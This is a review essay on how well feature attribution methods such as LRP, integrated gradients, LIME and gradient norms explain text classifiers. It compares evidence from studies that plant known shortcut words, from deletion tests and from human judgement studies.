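*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a small timestamp on its images, the timestamp predicts cancer, and the network may learn to use it. But the network may instead rely on medical signs, even if the timestamp is a perfect predictor. A clue added to the data is therefore the right answer for an attribution method only if the network uses it.

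They solve this by weakening the other evidence. They keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the timestamp according to the new label. A classifier that ignores the timestamp now has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, the rest of the image contains no information about the new label. On 1,000 test images, a classifier that ignores the timestamp would then have less than a one in a billion chance of getting 60% right, so a network that does clearly better must be using the timestamp.

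A network can also use the absence of a clue. Suppose positive images have a mark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. The network could recognise a negative image by the empty space at the top, and a method that highlighted this space would be right. Zhou and colleagues therefore count relevance as correct anywhere a mark could have been. This is harder for text, because a missing word has no position that could receive a score.

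### Networks built by hand

Hao set the LSTMs' weights by hand, so what they compute is known. In the network that checks whether a string has more a's than b's, gradient × input and integrated gradients correctly scored every a positively and every b negatively. When a string began with equal numbers of a's and b's, as "aabbb" does, LRP wrongly gave the letters in that opening stretch a score of zero. The memory cell is back at zero after "aabb", and because LRP distributes relevance in proportion to contributions, a cell at zero passes no relevance back to the earlier letters. When Hao left the gates slightly less open, the memory no longer returned exactly to zero. The proportion of test strings with this fault fell from 99.8% to 0.2%, but the network's accuracy fell to 90.1%.

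Hao did not test cell decomposition, but its formula is easy to apply here. For a string that begins with "ab", it scores the "a" at 0.43 and the "b" at −0.43, so it avoids LRP's mistake.

LRP did better on a network that predicts the next closing bracket. After "[([]", for example, the answer is ")", because "(" is the last bracket still open. The candidate values in this network saturate so strongly that all the gradient methods, including integrated gradients, scored every bracket zero. LRP highlighted the matching bracket.

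Hao also ran a deletion test on the two networks that detect certain pairs of letters. The test repeatedly removed the highest-scored letter and recalculated the scores until none of the pairs remained. Deletion works unusually well here because any string of letters is a valid input. The table gives the average percentage of the string removed, so lower is better.

| Method | Network that counts | Network that simulates an automaton |
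|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

On the automaton network, only occlusion did better than chance. This network clears its memory at every step, and both LRP and gradient × input assigned all the relevance for the predicted class to the last letter, as cell decomposition would. The two networks always give the same answers, so it is impossible to tell from their outputs which method will work. But trained LSTMs rarely saturate as completely as these do, so the results show how the methods can fail but not how often they do.

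### Adding and subtracting two numbers

Arras and colleagues used trained LSTMs in their 2019 evaluation, but gave them a task simple enough that the right answer is clear. The input is a sequence of pairs of values. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the first value is a number that matters, $n_a$ or $n_b$, and the second is zero. Everywhere else, the first value is zero and the second is a random filler. An LSTM with a single memory cell must output $n_a + n_b$ in the addition version of the task and $n_a - n_b$ in the subtraction version. About half of the networks trained on addition and a third of those trained on subtraction were almost exactly right, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. Arras and colleagues tested the methods on 50 such networks for each version.

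A good method should give the two numbers relevance scores that rise and fall with their contributions to the output, and give the fillers no relevance. On addition, four methods did this almost perfectly: gradient × input, occlusion, contextual decomposition, and LRP with the signal-take-all rule, which gives gates no relevance. Their scores correlated above 99.9% with both numbers. On subtraction, the correlation should be 100% for the first number and −100% for the second.

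| Method | Correlation with first number (%) | Correlation with second number (%) | Share of relevance on the two numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (signal-take-all) | 98.5 | −99.3 | 99.3 |
| Gradient × input | 97.9 | −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Occlusion | 99.0 | −69.0 | 25.4 |
| Contextual decomposition | −25.9 | −50.0 | 49.4 |

Subtraction is harder than addition because the order of the numbers matters. The LSTM has to treat the second number differently from the first, and Arras and colleagues point out that this requires its gates. They suggest that contextual decomposition fails because the gates saturate, which makes its way of splitting them inaccurate. Contextual decomposition's results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 39 points for the first number.

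They attribute occlusion's failure to the LSTM's training, in which every sequence contained two numbers, so its output becomes unreliable when one is missing. This can't be the whole explanation, because about three quarters of occlusion's relevance went to the fillers, and zeroing a filler leaves both numbers in place. In the subtraction task every filler was between 0.5 and 1, so no training step had two zeros. The LSTM may have learned to keep its memory unchanged when it receives a filler. In that case occlusion would be right to give the fillers some relevance, and the "known" answer would be incomplete, because the numbers that determine the correct output don't fully determine how the network computes it.

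The same possibility makes the other two methods' success less impressive. If a filler keeps a saturated gate open or closed, the filler's gradient is close to zero, and signal-take-all gives it no relevance for its effect on the gate. Both methods would then miss the filler's role but still get a perfect score.

Gradient × input also has a built-in advantage in this test. A network that accurately outputs $n_a - n_b$ must have a slope close to 1 for the first number and −1 for the second, however it does the calculation. Multiplying these slopes by the inputs gives the expected answer. A text classifier's score need not be linear, so the result is weak evidence of how well gradient × input works on text.

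### A different ranking in the same study

The same evaluation included the deletion test on a sentiment LSTM in which signal-take-all did far better than the other LRP rules. Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scored words first from correctly classified sentences and the lowest-scored words first from misclassified ones. The table compares signal-take-all with other kinds of method on the same scale of accuracy change, where random deletion is 0 and occlusion by probability is 100. Occlusion by probability is a natural upper reference because it measures almost the same thing as the test.

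| Method | Correctly classified sentences | Misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LRP (signal-take-all) | 97 | 49 |
| Occlusion by class score | 96 | 50 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Gradient × input | 66 | 31 |
| Gradient norm | 35 | −18 |

LRP is the only method that did well in both experiments. The results for contextual decomposition, occlusion and gradient × input depend on the experiment. Contextual decomposition failed at subtraction but comes close to the top here, while gradient × input went from nearly perfect at subtraction to well behind on the correctly classified sentences. The top three scores on those sentences are too close to rank, since the standard deviations were as high as 16 points.

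Arras and colleagues belong to the group that developed LRP and its signal-take-all rule, so their comparison is not independent. They seem to have treated the main competitor, contextual decomposition, fairly, because they used its published code and changed an index in it that improved its results. But they chose the tasks, and a task in which gates carry more of the evidence might have favoured a different method.

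### Planting words in real text

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted artificial words in real datasets to find out which method would help a developer notice that a classifier relies on a shortcut, a simple rule that works on the training data but not in general. For example, sentiment classifiers trained on film reviews learn to look for ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review.

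They used three kinds of shortcut, built from words that did not occur in the original data:

- **Single token:** one artificial word means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two words indicate the class, but only if a third artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and the one that comes first indicates the class.

To create a training example, they took a real text, inserted the artificial words at random positions and set the label according to the rule. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the words into some of the original texts without changing the label, so that neither word would predict the label on its own.

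The datasets were short sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank), full IMDB film reviews, which are about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. Bastings and colleagues trained a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer BERT on each combination of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM had an attention layer that combined the outputs from all positions, so the gradient had a shorter path to each word than in an LSTM that uses only its final state.

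The networks were tested on texts whose labels depended only on the artificial words, to check that they had learned the shortcuts. Every network got at least 99.7% right, whereas networks trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of at most 0.6 points, so the networks could still classify normally.

This is strong evidence for the single-token shortcut. A network that ignored either word would have to classify the texts containing it by their other content, which is unrelated to the new label. The check is weaker for the token in context. All the artificial test texts contained the third word, so a network that ignored it could still get 100%. The training texts with one word alone discourage this, but testing the networks on similar texts would have been a more direct check. If a network ignored the third word, a method that found only the other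 one would correctly explain the network but lose half its marks.

### What the methods found

The main metric is precision, the share of the planted words that appear at the top of a method's ranking. If $G(X)$ is the set of the $k$ planted words in text $X$, and $D$ is the set of test texts,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{X \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(X) \cap G(X)|}{k} ,$$

where $k$ is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other shortcuts. The second metric, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go on average to find all the planted words. If two planted words rank 1st and 30th, precision is 50% and the rank is 30.

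The table shows precision in per cent, averaged over the three datasets. Integrated gradients here explain the class score using 1,000 steps. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies of each text, in which an "unknown word" symbol replaces the masked words.

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: order | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
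| Gradient × input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 78 | 86 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 100 | 77 | 77 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

On the LSTM, every method except the gradient norm always found the single token. The two-word shortcuts were harder, and results varied by dataset. For the token in context, gradient × input found 76% of the planted words in the short sentences but only 35% in the full film reviews. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline found 72% and 67% on the same datasets, and 95% on the Wikipedia comments. Each network was trained only once, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

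On the LSTM, the gradient norm did better by mean rank than by precision. For the single token in Wikipedia comments, its precision was 37% but its mean rank was 2, so the planted word was usually at or very near the top. For the token in context in full reviews, its mean rank was 22, against 212 for gradient × input and 161 for a random order. A developer reading down the list would have found both planted words much sooner with the gradient norm. Gradient × input must often have placed one of them near the bottom, which suggests that it gave that word a negative score.

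A negative score for the second word in an ordered pair may be faithful to the network. That word would indicate the other class if it came first, so the network might use it as weak evidence for that class, outweighed by the first word. The test would still count the score as a miss, because its known answer is that both words support the prediction.

On BERT, the ranking is almost reversed. The gradient norm scored at least 96% on eight of the nine dataset-shortcut combinations and 87% on the ninth, while gradient × input never exceeded 59%. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy. That might explain why the gradient norm works, but not why multiplying the gradient by the embedding makes the results so much worse.

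BERT's first step may explain this. It rescales each position's embedding to a standard size, which discards its original length. Gradient × input measures how the output would change if an embedding became slightly longer. If the scores refer to the embeddings just before the rescaling, that change is close to zero for every word, however important the word is. This would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input on all nine combinations. BERT's output would stay the same until all the embeddings had shrunk almost to zero, and the gradients along the way would differ only by a factor common to all the words.

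### Settings that changed the results

Some of the largest differences came from how Bastings and colleagues configured a method. It made little difference whether they measured the gradient's length as the square root of the summed squares or as the sum of absolute values. Averaging the signed entries, as some earlier studies had done, reduced precision on BERT to 34–46%, because positive and negative entries cancel. Hao's simplest gradient score, the sum of the entries, had the same flaw and gave every letter a score of zero in the counting network, where the derivatives for a and b are exact opposites.

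Using the probability instead of the class score made no real difference to the gradient norm or gradient × input. Both classifiers had a single output, so the switch multiplied the gradient for every word in a text by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. For integrated gradients, this factor changes along the path from the baseline, so the ranking of words can change too. On the LSTM trained on full reviews, the precision of integrated gradients for the single token fell from 100% with the class score to 75% with the probability. On BERT trained on Wikipedia comments, it fell from 70% to 28% with a mask baseline.

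The baseline mattered even more on BERT. For the single token in full reviews, precision was 99% with the mask embedding, 59% with zeros and 28% with the embedding that BERT uses to pad short texts. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped, so a poor approximation of the integral was not the main problem. On the LSTM, LIME's precision for the token in context in full reviews rose from 50% to 66% when the number of altered copies increased from 100 to 1,000, but it did not improve further with 3,000.

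In practice, a developer has no planted word to help choose these settings. They could plant one in a copy of the data and train a second network on it, but they would then have to assume that the settings that work best for a planted word also work best for natural evidence.

Bastings and colleagues did not test LRP, cell decomposition or contextual decomposition, so their results can't be used to rank decomposition against gradients on LSTMs. They also did not test a convolutional network. The closest evidence for convolutional networks comes from Godin and colleagues, who found that contextual decomposition always identified an artificial character in Spanish words.

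### Are planted words like natural evidence?

A planted word is unusually easy to find because it always predicts the label and the network learns its embedding from scratch for that purpose. In ordinary text, the evidence is usually spread over several weakly informative words. On the LSTM, gradient × input found the single planted word every time, but it scored only 59% on Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup hybrids and 14% on the human word lists. The attention layer in Bastings and colleagues' LSTM may explain part of this gap, but finding one decisive word every time doesn't mean that a method will do well on natural text.

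In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) object that earlier tests of this kind cover only extreme cases. They added one real actor's name to positive film reviews and another's to negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 as a classifier. Only 72 of the training reviews (0.3%) contained a planted name, but GPT-2 still came to rely partly on the names. It correctly classified 84% of positive reviews with the original actor's name and 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced it. When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, it misclassified every review with the wrong actor.

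If a network relies only partly on a planted name, a method need not rank that name first. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared the scores that a method gave the planted name with those it gave a random name in the same reviews. LIME and their own method both separated the two names better than integrated gradients did. Their method traces the output of GPT-2's most influential attention heads back to the words, and it needs only one run of the network, while LIME needed 3,000. The test used the absolute value of each score, so it can't show whether a method correctly identified the name as evidence for a negative review.

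Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *GECOBench*, used more natural evidence. They rewrote 1,610 sentences in male, female and non-binary versions that differ only in words such as "she" and "his", and trained networks to tell the versions apart. Integrated gradients put the most relevance on the gendered words in every version of BERT they tested, while gradient × input did best on a small attention network trained from scratch. The gendered words are the only useful evidence in the data, but a network that learned stereotypes from earlier training might also use other words. Wilming and colleagues give such bias as one reason for the lower scores on BERT. Their test is therefore less certain than one with planted words, because a low score may be due to the network rather than the method.

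Evidence suggests that one of the surprising results with planted words also holds for ordinary sentences, at least for BERT. Arras and colleagues tested transformers on verb agreement in 2025. When they scored tokens by the size of BERT's gradient, the subject was among the top two in 77.5% of cases, compared with 29.2% for gradient × input and 8.0% for random scores.

Attribution methods still have difficulty identifying the effect of evidence that is missing from a text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses 100 pairs of texts that differ by a small edit, and tests whether attribution methods identify which of a language model's internal features the edit changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP and integrated gradients scored 0.79 when the edit inserted something, but only 0.51 to 0.52 when it removed something.

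## Do deletion tests and human judgements agree on the best method?

Planted words give a test a known answer, but they are easier to find than ordinary evidence. For ordinary texts, researchers usually either delete the highest-scored words and measure the effect on the network, or compare the scores with what people consider important. Deletion is meant to measure how faithful the scores are to the network, while comparison with people measures how plausible they are, so the two tests may favour different methods. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) applied both kinds of test to a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, and concluded that gradient-based methods work best on all three.

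### One winner for three networks

The study used three datasets in which people had marked the important words. In e-SNLI, the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets contain film reviews, which average 835 tokens, and short tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Each network was trained five times from different random starts.

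Three of the six methods change the text: occlusion, LIME and Shapley sampling, which estimates the same kind of average contribution as SHAP. The other three use gradients: the gradient alone, the gradient multiplied by the input, and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at ReLU units. Each word's gradient score is a vector, which was reduced to one number by either averaging its entries or taking its length.

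For the gradient multiplied by the input, averaging gives the dot product divided by a constant, so it ranks the words of a text exactly as gradient × input does. Taking the length gives a different score that is never negative. We call this score unsigned gradient × input.

Atanasova and colleagues measured five properties of each method:

- Human agreement is the average precision of the ranking, which is highest when all the words that people marked come before all the others.
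- For faithfulness, they masked 0, 10, 20 and up to 100% of the tokens, highest-scored first, and took the area under the curve of the network's performance. A lower value is better, because it means that performance fell quickly.
- Confidence indication is how accurately a simple model can predict the network's confidence from the difference between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
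- Rationale consistency is the correlation between two differences: how much two copies of a network differ in their internal activations on a text, and how much their relevance scores for it differ.
- Dataset consistency is the same correlation for pairs of texts and a single network.

They scaled all five to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. Unsigned gradient scores came first in seven of the nine combinations of network and dataset, and LIME in the other two. The table shows the results for faithfulness and human agreement, with human agreement multiplied by 100.

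| Network | Method | Deletion, e-SNLI (lower is better) | Deletion, films | Deletion, tweets | Human, e-SNLI (higher is better) | Human, films | Human, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unsigned gradient × input | 31.6 | 49.2 | 35.9 | 58.0 | 11.3 | 77.4 |
| | Gradient × input | 47.1 | 62.1 | 64.5 | 43.5 | 12.1 | 73.6 |
| | Occlusion | 54.3 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 48.7 | 9.0 | 76.0 |
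| | LIME | 56.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 | 46.6 | 12.5 | 73.7 |
| | Shapley sampling | 51.8 | 59.7 | 64.7 | 47.1 | 11.9 | 78.9 |
| LSTM | Unsigned gradient × input | 38.0 | 36.0 | 36.8 | 51.1 | 11.0 | 69.7 |
| | Gradient × input | 49.5 | 43.6 | 48.7 | 36.4 | 9.8 | 57.0 |
| | Occlusion | 54.7 | 45.0 | 48.7 | 35.8 | 8.6 | 69.4 |
| | LIME | 51.9 | 44.4 | 55.0 | 42.9 | 8.9 | 63.8 |
| | Shapley sampling | 51.1 | 44.1 | 54.0 | 39.6 | 8.6 | 60.5 |
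| BERT | Unsigned gradient × input | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 62.4 | 19.3 | 77.4 |
| | Gradient × input | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 | 35.6 | 11.8 | 62.0 |
| | Occlusion | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 | 53.7 | 9.1 | 71.0 |
| | LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 | 46.5 | 12.7 | 74.5 |
| | Shapley sampling | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 | 16.8 | 71.6 |
| All | Random order | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 29.7 | 7.9 | 57.3 |

Deletion tests and human judgements mostly agree on the best method. The plain gradient norm did about as well as unsigned gradient × input, and on e-SNLI and the tweets, one of these two came first in both tests on every network. The tests agree less about the other methods. For the convolutional network on tweets, Shapley sampling matched people's choices better than unsigned gradient × input did, but it did worse than a random order in the deletion test.

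We can learn little from the film reviews. In the deletion test, even the best method did no better than random order on the convolutional network and BERT. The LSTM's figures were lower, but that doesn't mean its explanations were better. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.57, so its curve started low. The study also gives only one random figure per dataset, rather than one for each network.

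### What the winner leaves out

Atanasova and colleagues found that unsigned gradients beat occlusion, LIME, Shapley sampling and signed gradients in these tests. They did not test LRP, DeepLIFT or any decomposition method, so their results can't contradict the claim that decomposition suits LSTMs.

A score without a sign is also at little disadvantage here. People marked the words that mattered, and in a short text most of these support the correct class. In the deletion test, removing a word that counts strongly for or against a class takes away information, which tends to lower performance. The sign matters more in hybrid documents, which mix evidence for several classes, and there the gradient norm could do worse than choosing a word at random.

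Of the five properties, only confidence indication compares the scores for different classes, and the unsigned gradients did worse on it. For the convolutional network on e-SNLI, with each confidence level weighted equally, the average error in predicting confidence was 0.225 with the gradient norm and 0.133 with Shapley sampling.

The poor results for signed scores are harder to accept. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging many entries smooths out the differences between words, but dividing every score by the same constant can't change their order, and both tests in the table depend only on the order. On the convolutional network, occlusion, LIME, Shapley sampling and gradient × input all did worse than random order on two of the three datasets. This is most surprising for occlusion, which works by removing words. Atanasova and colleagues do not explain this, and I would want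 to see the result repeated before relying on it.

Later deletion tests on transformers rank the methods differently. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, counted how many tokens they had to replace, highest-scored first, before the prediction changed. For BERT on film reviews, they had to replace 10% of the tokens with SHAP, 46% with the gradient norm and 58% in random order. Gradient × input usually did much worse than the norm, as Atanasova and colleagues also found. Whether a method gives signed scores therefore does not fully explain how well it does on transformers, since signed methods include both the best and some of the worst.

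Even within the 2020 study, the best method depends on the property and the network. Occlusion had the highest rationale consistency for the LSTM on all three datasets. Atanasova and colleagues suggest this may mean that simple methods that ignore a network's internals suit LSTMs best.

### Older deletion tests on convolutional networks

The deletion test for text classifiers goes back to *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016), in which Arras, Horn and colleagues compared LRP with the squared gradient norm. Their convolutional network, trained on 20 Newsgroups, had 800 filters, each spanning two words, and reached 80.2% accuracy. In *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016), the same group added networks with windows of one and three words and a third experiment. They zeroed up to 50 words in each of the 4,963 test posts that had at least 100 words.

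Two of the experiments used the same design as the group's later tests on the sentiment LSTM. In correctly classified posts, deleting the words with the highest scores for the true class lowered accuracy fastest with LRP, and the gradient norm also lowered it faster than random deletion. In misclassified posts, deleting the lowest-scored words raised accuracy with LRP, but the gradient norm did worse than random deletion, as it later did on the LSTM. The third experiment deleted the words with the highest scores for the wrong class that the network had chosen, and LRP again had the largest effect.

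Signed scores can show that a word counts against a class. In a post from a newsgroup about space, LRP gave "ride" a strongly negative score for classes other than motorcycles. The gradient norm faintly highlighted the word as if it supported those classes.

LRP is close to gradient × input on a network of this kind. These experiments therefore favour a signed score over an unsigned one on a convolutional network, the opposite of what Atanasova and colleagues found. The first experiment is the stronger evidence, because it tests only whether a method finds words that support the correct class, and the gradient norm still did worse. The studies differ in their data and in how they remove words, but neither difference obviously explains the reversal.

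Arras and colleagues also tested relevance scores by using them to summarise each post as a vector. They multiplied each word's embedding by the word's relevance and added up the results. A nearest-neighbour classifier then labelled half of the test posts by comparing their vectors with those of the other half. A finer version weighted each entry of an embedding by its own relevance.

| Weighting of the embeddings (two-word network) | Accuracy (%) |
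|---|---|
| LRP, entry by entry | 80.8 |
| Squared gradient, entry by entry | 79.9 |
| LRP, word by word | 78.5 |
| Squared gradient norm, word by word | 77.7 |
| Rarity of the word | 68.2 |
| None | 62.1 |

Weighting by either kind of relevance is far better than no weighting, but LRP's lead over the gradient is less than one point. The test is also a weak check on which words the network used. The scores explain the class that the network predicted, so the weighted sum contains information about that prediction, which a nearest-neighbour classifier can recover. This may be why the best result, 80.8%, is so close to the network's own 80.2%.

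### What people could do with the explanations

Human judgements can come from tasks as well as from lists of marked words. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gave people three tasks based on explanations of convolutional networks. One pair of networks classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and another pair sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. Crowd workers did the tasks for the reviews, and graduates and postgraduate students did them for the abstracts.

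In the first task, participants saw the same text twice, with highlights from a well-trained network and from a worse one, and chose the more reasonable network. In the second, they saw only the three top-scoring fragments and guessed the class of the text. The third used texts on which the network was unsure. Participants saw three fragments supporting the predicted class, three against it, and the network's probabilities, then guessed the true class. The method gained 1 point for a confident correct answer and 0.5 for an unsure one, and lost the same amounts for wrong answers.

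The nine methods included random words and random n-grams as baselines. LRP and DeepLIFT each appeared in two versions, one for single words and one for n-grams. The study also introduced two methods for convolutional networks. Grad-CAM-Text multiplies each pooled filter value by its gradient, keeping only positive gradients when finding evidence for a class, and assigns the result to the words of the n-gram that the filter selected. The other method trains decision trees to imitate the layers after pooling and shows the n-grams a tree uses to reach its decision.

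| Method | Better network: reviews | Better network: abstracts | Guess the prediction: reviews | Guess the prediction: abstracts | Unsure cases: reviews | Unsure cases: abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
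| DeepLIFT, n-grams | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random n-grams | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The first task has no clear winner. On the reviews, no method did significantly better than random highlights, and the crowd workers hardly agreed with each other. On the abstracts, LRP with n-grams scored highest, and higher still (0.24) when both networks were right. LIME did best on the second task by a wide margin. In the third, the decision trees came first on the reviews but last on the abstracts, while LRP with n-grams did consistently well. Its scores were still low, though, and on the reviews the differences from random words were not significant.

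LIME's win in the second task shows that its explanations were the most plausible to people. The network narrowly classified one lukewarm review of kitchen tongs as positive. LIME's top evidence was "comfortably", "wanted" and "helps", and LRP's was "are", "not" and "6". Nobody could guess "positive" from LRP's words, but the network may still have used them. A method that correctly picked out the surname "Kolstad" as evidence would also fail this task.

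LRP did worst on reviews the network misclassified, where it scored −0.01 with single words, against LIME's 0.64. One likely reason is that LRP explains the class score, while LIME explains the probability. Poerner and colleagues suspected the same cause when LRP did relatively poorly on some of their Yelp networks.

Deletion tests and human judgements disagree on convolutional networks. LIME helped people most when they guessed a model's prediction, but in Atanasova and colleagues' deletion test it matched or did worse than random order on all three datasets. LRP beat the gradient norm in Arras and colleagues' word-deletion test, but people found the single words it chose hard to interpret.

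### Broken sentences

Deleting the most important words from a text makes it unlike the texts the network saw in training. If the prediction changes, it may be because the text is unusual rather than because evidence was removed.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that this usual form of the objection fails. For a given trained network, replacing the words is clearly what changed the output. A different network, whose training had included such texts, might have reacted differently.

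They replace it with a better objection. If a BERT model learns the sentiment of single words, explaining a prediction means replacing the only word with the mask symbol, so every explanation depends on the model's output for a lone mask. The model never learned what to output there, so that output depends largely on the random starting weights and other accidents. The resulting relevance score therefore doesn't reflect what the network learned from data, which is what people expect it to do.

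Their remedy is to also train the network on a copy of each training text that has the same label but keeps only 5 to 50% of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets, and the networks became much more robust to missing words. But this has to be planned before training, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an existing classifier.

If a network reacts erratically to broken text, every method's result becomes noisier. This makes small differences between methods unreliable but doesn't necessarily favour one method. The risk of systematic bias is greatest for methods that also work by breaking the text, because they can pick up the same erratic reactions as the test.

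### Tests that a method can win by definition

Occlusion measures almost the same thing as a deletion test. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) proves that occlusion is the best possible method on two such tests. One checks whether removing the top word changes the decision. The other correlates each word's score with the drop in the output when that word alone is removed.

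Occlusion's advantage shrinks when a test removes several words, because occlusion underrates repeated evidence. The most common tests remove more and more words. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the highest-scored words are removed one by one, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the average fall when only the highest-scored words are kept, and lower is better.

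Zhou and Shah then ask why anyone should use a method that tends to do well on a test instead of searching for the ranking that does best on it. They ran this search for a RoBERTa model, a variant of BERT, on single sentences from film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so higher is better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.578 |
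| Integrated gradients | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.469 |
| Gradient norm | 0.218 |
| Random | 0.006 |

Occlusion came fourth of the five standard methods, so its built-in advantage doesn't determine the outcome of tests of this kind. The gradient norm, which did very well in the evaluation by Atanasova and colleagues, came last.

Zhou and Shah report that their search, though tuned to one deletion test, also did well on average on several other deletion measures and was competitive in tests with a known answer. Hase and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own search methods. Under an equal computing budget, one of these consistently beat a random search, and no other method did, including LIME and integrated gradients. If deletion defines what makes an explanation faithful, there is little reason to use anything but a search. People who prefer LRP or decomposition must think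 that a good explanation involves something more, such as how the network reached its answer on the unaltered text.

### Scores from different networks

Atanasova and colleagues found that, on e-SNLI, six of their nine methods had their best deletion score on the convolutional network. They attribute this to the network's simple architecture. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* why comparing deletion scores across models is unreliable.

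Two linear models each have four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has weights 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each model outputs 1, and its weights are the correct relevance scores. Removing the inputs from most to least relevant lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second model gets a better score because it relies on fewer inputs.

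Real networks differ even more. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest average fall that any ranking could achieve was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. A result of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result $A$ by the lowest and highest values possible for that network and text:

$$A_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - A_{\min}}{A_{\max} - A_{\min}} .$$

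Finding the two limits exactly requires trying every order of the words, so longer texts need an approximate search, which took about a minute for a hundred-word text on BERT.

Rescaling often changed which network seemed to have the more faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of the methods on a given network. The rank correlation between the original and rescaled results was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, and as low as 0.25 for networks. A deletion test can therefore still help to choose a method for one LSTM, but without rescaling it can't show that convolutional networks are easier to explain than LSTMs. Arras and colleagues had already given a similar warning in 2016, and proposed their document vectors partly to avoid the problem.

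Edin and colleagues suspect that other measures share the weakness. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, no scores can satisfy Sensitivity-n, the test that Ancona and colleagues used. Removing one word changes nothing, so each word must score 0, but removing both changes the output by 1, so their scores must add up to 1.

Researchers still use deletion tests and work to improve them. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) measures comprehensiveness and sufficiency on language models by removing or keeping the top 10 to 50% of tokens. *Noiser* (2025) uses a softer version that randomly masks parts of each token's vector in proportion to its score, so the result depends on the sizes of the scores as well as their order. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares methods that highlight single tokens with methods that highlight pairs or longer spans,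 removing the same number of tokens for each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that aren't equivalent. One of them tests for completeness, which integrated gradients satisfy by construction.

### Networks with random weights

If an explanation reflects what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tests this on image classifiers by randomizing the weights, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the new explanation with the old one.

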